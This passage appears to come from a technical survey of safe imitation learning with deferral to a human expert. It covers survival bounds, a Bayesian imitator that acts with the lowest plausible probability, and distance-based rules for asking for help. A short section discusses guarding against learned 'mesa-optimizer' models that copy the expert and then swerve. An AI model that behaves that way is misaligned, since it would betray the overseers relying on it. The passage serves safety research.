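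Stopping runs early cut an 8-billion-parameter agent's token use on SWE-bench Lite by 34% and raised the precision of its outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. The system wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. It waits for evidence to build up, so it is better suited to runs that can be abandoned or restarted than to tasks where the first mistake does irreversible damage.

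## Deferral in a single run that never resets

In all the methods so far, the system can start again. DAgger runs new episodes in every round, and a car that hits the barrier is back in its lane for the next attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) contrasts a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. The second agent has a single run of T steps, and T may have no limit.

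A single run that never resets has no episodes to defer. Giving the expert the whole run would mean never using the imitator, so the system can only defer single steps or stretches of steps. Mistakes also matter more, because one that nobody can repair spoils the rest of the run. Training in a simulator would help if the simulator were accurate enough, but often it isn't. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an imitator that answers a software company's clients by email. A damaged relationship with a client can't be restarted, and no simulation could cover everything that clients might need.

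### Survival as a product

Let ε_t be the chance of disaster at step t, given that there has been none before. The chance of getting through T steps is then

survival = (1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_T)

The steps needn't be independent, because each ε_t is conditional on the earlier steps. If ε_t is always 0.001, the probability of surviving 1000 steps is 36.8%, and the probability of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. A gate that catches 90% of the disasters only delays failure, since the survival probability still falls to 36.8%, but after 10,000 steps instead of 1000.

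Two inequalities show what lasting survival requires:

1 − (ε_1 + … + ε_T) ≤ survival ≤ e^−(ε_1 + … + ε_T)

If the sum of the ε_t grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and eventual disaster is almost certain. If the sum stays bounded and no single step is certain to end in disaster, the system has a positive chance of surviving forever.

Survival can fall to zero even when the error rate does. With ε_t = 1/(t + 1), survival is exactly 1/(T + 1), which is 1 in 1000 after 999 steps. With ε_t = 1/(t + 1)², the sum of the error rates is finite and survival never falls below one half. The average error rate goes to zero in both cases, so the usual online learning guarantee, that average regret vanishes, doesn't distinguish them.

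Learning by trial and error makes this worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any environment. These agents must keep trying everything to be sure they miss nothing. Unless the environment offers something close to permanent maximum reward, any given event, including the agent's destruction, either happens with probability 1 or stops being regularly within the agent's reach.

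*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to one choice. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learner can do well on its own, but asking an expert once solves the problem.

### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for unbroken runs. It has a finite or countable list of models of the expert, each of which gives a probability for every action after any history. The list may include models that depend on everything that has happened so far. Each model starts with a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

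1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps on which the expert acted.
2. It keeps the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it defers to the expert for one step.

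Here is an illustration with two models and two actions:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.7, so the imitator defers with probability θ = 0.3. If A is the true expert, the system as a whole goes left with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 and right with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

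Suppose both models start with a weight of 0.5. A's weight rises to 0.6 if the expert goes left on the first deferral and falls to 0.2 if it goes right. With α = 0.01, the imitator drops B once B's weight falls below 0.01. This takes about 20 expert steps on average, spread over roughly 70 steps of the run. From then on, the imitator behaves like A and never defers.

As in knows-what-it-knows learning, the imitator asks when the remaining candidates disagree. But these candidates act at random, so one answer rarely rules any of them out, and an unlucky series of answers could make the imitator drop the true model. One divided by the weight of A, the true model here, gives a bound on this risk. This number starts at 2. After one answer from the expert, it is 1/0.6 with probability 0.9 and 1/0.2 with probability 0.1, so its average is still 2. Because the average never rises, the chance that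 the number ever reaches 100, where the imitator would drop A, is at most 2/100. In general, the true model stays plausible for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

The lowest-probability rule also protects against a model that matches the expert for 10,000 steps and then swerves. An imitator that followed its single best model might swerve too, but this one won't do so on its own if the true model is still plausible and gives swerving a probability of zero. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, applies this idea to "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue goals of their own. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related idea, that a reinforcement learner should avoid anything its trusted model "mightn't do", instead of anything it "wouldn't do".

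Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency in which an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee chooses "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator deferred on an average of 487 steps, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator deferred on about 4% of requests.

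### Why the number of deferrals grows more slowly than the run

The main theorem limits the total of the cubed deferral probabilities over an endless run:

average of (θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …) ≤ D, where D = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. The cube appears because the imitator sees the expert's action only when it defers, which happens with probability θ. If it saw the action at every step, the squared disagreement among the plausible models would have a finite total. Because it doesn't, the proof bounds the total of θ × θ² instead.

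To get a bound on the number of deferrals, we can use the fact that the cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes. Over T steps, the average of θ³ is at most D/T, so the average of θ is at most (D/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives

expected expert steps ≤ D^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

A run eight times as long therefore allows only four times as many expert steps. The imitator may go on deferring forever, but more and more rarely. (The paper's summary of a later proof gives the growth as T², which can't be right for a sum of T probabilities. The full proof uses T^(2/3).)

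The constant is enormous, though. In the two-model example, D is 120 million and its cube root is about 493. The bound therefore allows deferral on 49% of the steps in a run of a billion and on 4.9% in a run of a trillion, although about 20 expert steps were enough. For the travel agency, where α was 10^−14, D is about 2 × 10^50, so the bound doesn't limit deferral in any run with fewer steps than that. The theorem shows that deferrals must eventually become rare, but the simulation is better evidence of how soon.

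### Keeping rare events rare

While the true model is plausible, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the expert would. Including deferrals, the system takes each action with at most 1 + θ times the expert's probability. In the example, the system goes right with probability 0.13, 1.3 times the expert's 0.1.

This has a useful consequence for survival. Since θ is at most 1, the system's chance of disaster at any step is at most twice what the expert's would be from the same history. Suppose the expert's chance of disaster at step t is at most e_t whatever happened before. Then

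chance that the system ever meets disaster ≤ 2 × (e_1 + e_2 + …) + α/w

If the expert's risks add up to a small number, so do the system's.

Often we know less than this, perhaps only that disaster is rare when the expert acts alone throughout, and not how the expert would do in situations the imitator gets into. The factors of 1 + θ then multiply, so fifty steps with θ = 0.3 can make a particular sequence of events up to 1.3^50, or about 500,000, times as likely. In an unlikely sequence, the models may also disagree for unusually long.

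Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case, but it is weak. Rearranging their proof shows that, to keep an event's probability under the system below δ, it is enough for its probability under the expert to be below

δ × e^−(T²D/δ)^(1/3)

In the two-model example with T = 1000 and δ = 1%, this is about 1 in 10^99,000. The bound is therefore most useful for events that the expert would never cause, which also have zero probability under the system as long as the true model stays plausible. Unlike the earlier bounds on loss, this one doesn't assume a maximum loss, so it holds however bad the event is.

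The guarantees require, among other things, that the list include the true expert, which is the realizability assumption again. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computer model will never match a real person exactly.

The developer must also choose α well below w without knowing w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it defer more. Letting the expert act for the first N steps can raise the true model's weight and so allow a larger α. The weight rises quickly if each of the expert's actions contradicts a large share of the models, but it barely rises if one model disagrees with the expert only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on.

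Finally, the bounds on rare events require an action to have the same effect whoever chose it. This assumption fails if a client reads the same email differently after learning that a machine wrote it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

The Bayesian imitator needs a prior and must track every model's weight. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the distance between states to decide when to ask. In their setting, each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to survive almost as often as the expert would. The learner never observes these chances and learns only from the expert's actions.

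They first prove that asking on a vanishing share of steps isn't enough in general. In one example, states are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. The safe action in one section gives no information about any other. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the risky action on about 45% of steps, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the expert always survives. With suitably chosen sections, the learner's chance of survival goes to zero as runs get longer.

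To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the Littlestone dimension d, the most mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that sees the right answer after every step. For a class of 1,024 policies, d is at most 10. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the class contains every possible pattern of two actions. If only the VC dimension is finite, they also need to assume that no tiny region of states is too likely.

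They also assume what they call local generalization, which means that an action the expert takes in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Write q(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s. Then for any two states s and s′,

|q(s, expert's action in s) − q(s, expert's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

For example, the right treatment for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the developer would need a measure of distance that puts the two spots far apart.

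The 2025 paper gives a simplified form of the algorithm. At each step:

1. The learner draws an action from a vote among the candidate policies, weighted by how well each has matched the expert so far.
2. It looks through the states stored from earlier deferrals in which the expert took this same action. If none is within a distance ρ, it defers and stores the expert's answer.
3. Otherwise, it executes the action itself.
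4. On a small random share of steps, it also uses the expert's label to update the weights of the vote.

A mistake is possible only when the proposed action matches what the expert did in a state within ρ. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most L × ρ to the chance of catastrophe, so

extra chance of catastrophe ≤ L × ρ × number of mistakes

The vote limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the learner receives labels on k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes at most about d × T/k mistakes on average. Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, with T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and L = 0.1. The paper's formulas give ρ = 0.001 and k of about 31,600, so the learner makes at most about 316 mistakes on average, and the extra chance of catastrophe is at most about 0.1 × 0.001 × 316, or 3.2%. Deferrals in unfamiliar states add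 at most a few thousand questions, ignoring constants.

This extra chance goes to zero as T grows, even though risk accumulates during the run, because the learner uses T to set ρ and k. A learner that plans for a longer run is therefore more careful from the start. If the run's length is unknown, the learner can start with a short plan and double T each time the plan runs out. In the example, each new plan adds about 0.84 times as much risk as the last, so the total risk stays bounded, which is necessary for lasting survival.

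The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. With n numbers, the expected total grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers per state | Share of steps with a question, T = 1,000,000 | Run length at which the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^4 steps |
| 4 | 25% | 10^10 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 steps |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is useful only if a few of them capture everything that matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the growth is barely slower than T. They expect that starting with recorded demonstrations could help a lot.

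### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can survive as well as the expert would from the same states and still do badly. Once it has entered the bad branch of a fork, for example, it does exactly as well as an expert placed in that branch, because no action there makes any difference.

The 2025 paper therefore uses the ordinary loss, with the expert and the imitator running separately from the same start. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and apply local generalization to the next state. If the learner copies the expert's action from a state at distance ρ, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most L × ρ.

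Each mistake therefore makes the two runs diverge with probability at most L × ρ, and a divergence can lose up to one point on each remaining step. The loss is at most roughly

T × L × ρ × number of mistakes

plus one point for each mistake itself. In the one-number example, that is about 32,000 points out of a million. The loss can grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same rate as the number of questions, so both shrink to nothing as a share of the run.

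DAgger's linear bound requires recoverability μ to be small in every state the imitator can reach. Deferral allows μ to be as large as T in some states, because the system defers wherever it has no similar case to rely on.

### An expert who errs

Both approaches are guaranteed only to do about as well as the expert. If the expert has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster on each step, whatever the state, even a perfect imitator has only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe expert exists for it.

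Occasional slips by the expert cause a different problem. Suppose a distracted driver once steers straight in a bend. A Bayesian model that gave this action zero probability is ruled out permanently, so the list must include models that allow for slips. But once the imitator has settled on such a model, it will reproduce the slips as often as the driver makes them. The distance rule assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. After the slip, steering straight counts as familiar near that bend, and only the vote among policies prevents the system from doing it again.

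A system that observes rewards can do better than its expert. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that maximizes its reward in the worst case among its plausible models of the world, and defers when the expert seems likely to earn more than that worst-case reward. Its performance eventually at least matches the expert's, and its deferral probability goes to zero. With high probability, it also never causes certain kinds of event that haven't happened before, though this guarantee no longer covers such an event once the expert has caused it.

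Cohen and Hutter also point out that an expert may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the expert would never take those actions when acting alone. It is therefore safer to ask the expert what to do than to ask whether the imitator's plan looks acceptable.

### A state unlike any seen before

Suppose the car reaches a flooded road for the first time. The distance rule defers if the flooded road is far from every stored state, whatever actions the candidate policies would take. The Bayesian imitator defers only if its plausible models disagree. If none of its models accounts for water, they may all favor driving on, and the imitator will then drive on without deferring. The imitator's guarantee rules out this case by assuming that one of its models is the true expert, who presumably would stop.

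The distance rule may fail on black ice, because the camera image looks almost the same as on a dry road. The nearest stored state therefore seems close, and the car drives on. The guarantee assumes the system computes the relevant distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. A Bayesian imitator's models can use the whole history, so it might still defer here if some of its plausible models take account of an earlier frost warning.

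The distance rule can also waste questions. A dry road with unusual paint may count as unfamiliar even though every reasonable driver would hold straight. The Bayesian imitator would stay in control there because its models predict the same action. Neither method is practical yet for complex tasks. Plaut and colleagues criticize Bayesian methods for needing too much computation, but their own algorithms keep a weight for every policy in a large set that approximates the full class. In the 2024 version, the bound on the size of that set is about 10^56 for a class of VC dimension 10, one number per state and a million steps.

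Both methods also rely on an expert who is available in a new state and knows what to do there. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no expert and can only follow a given policy or do nothing. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out where the policy would help, and its average regret can't be guaranteed to vanish.
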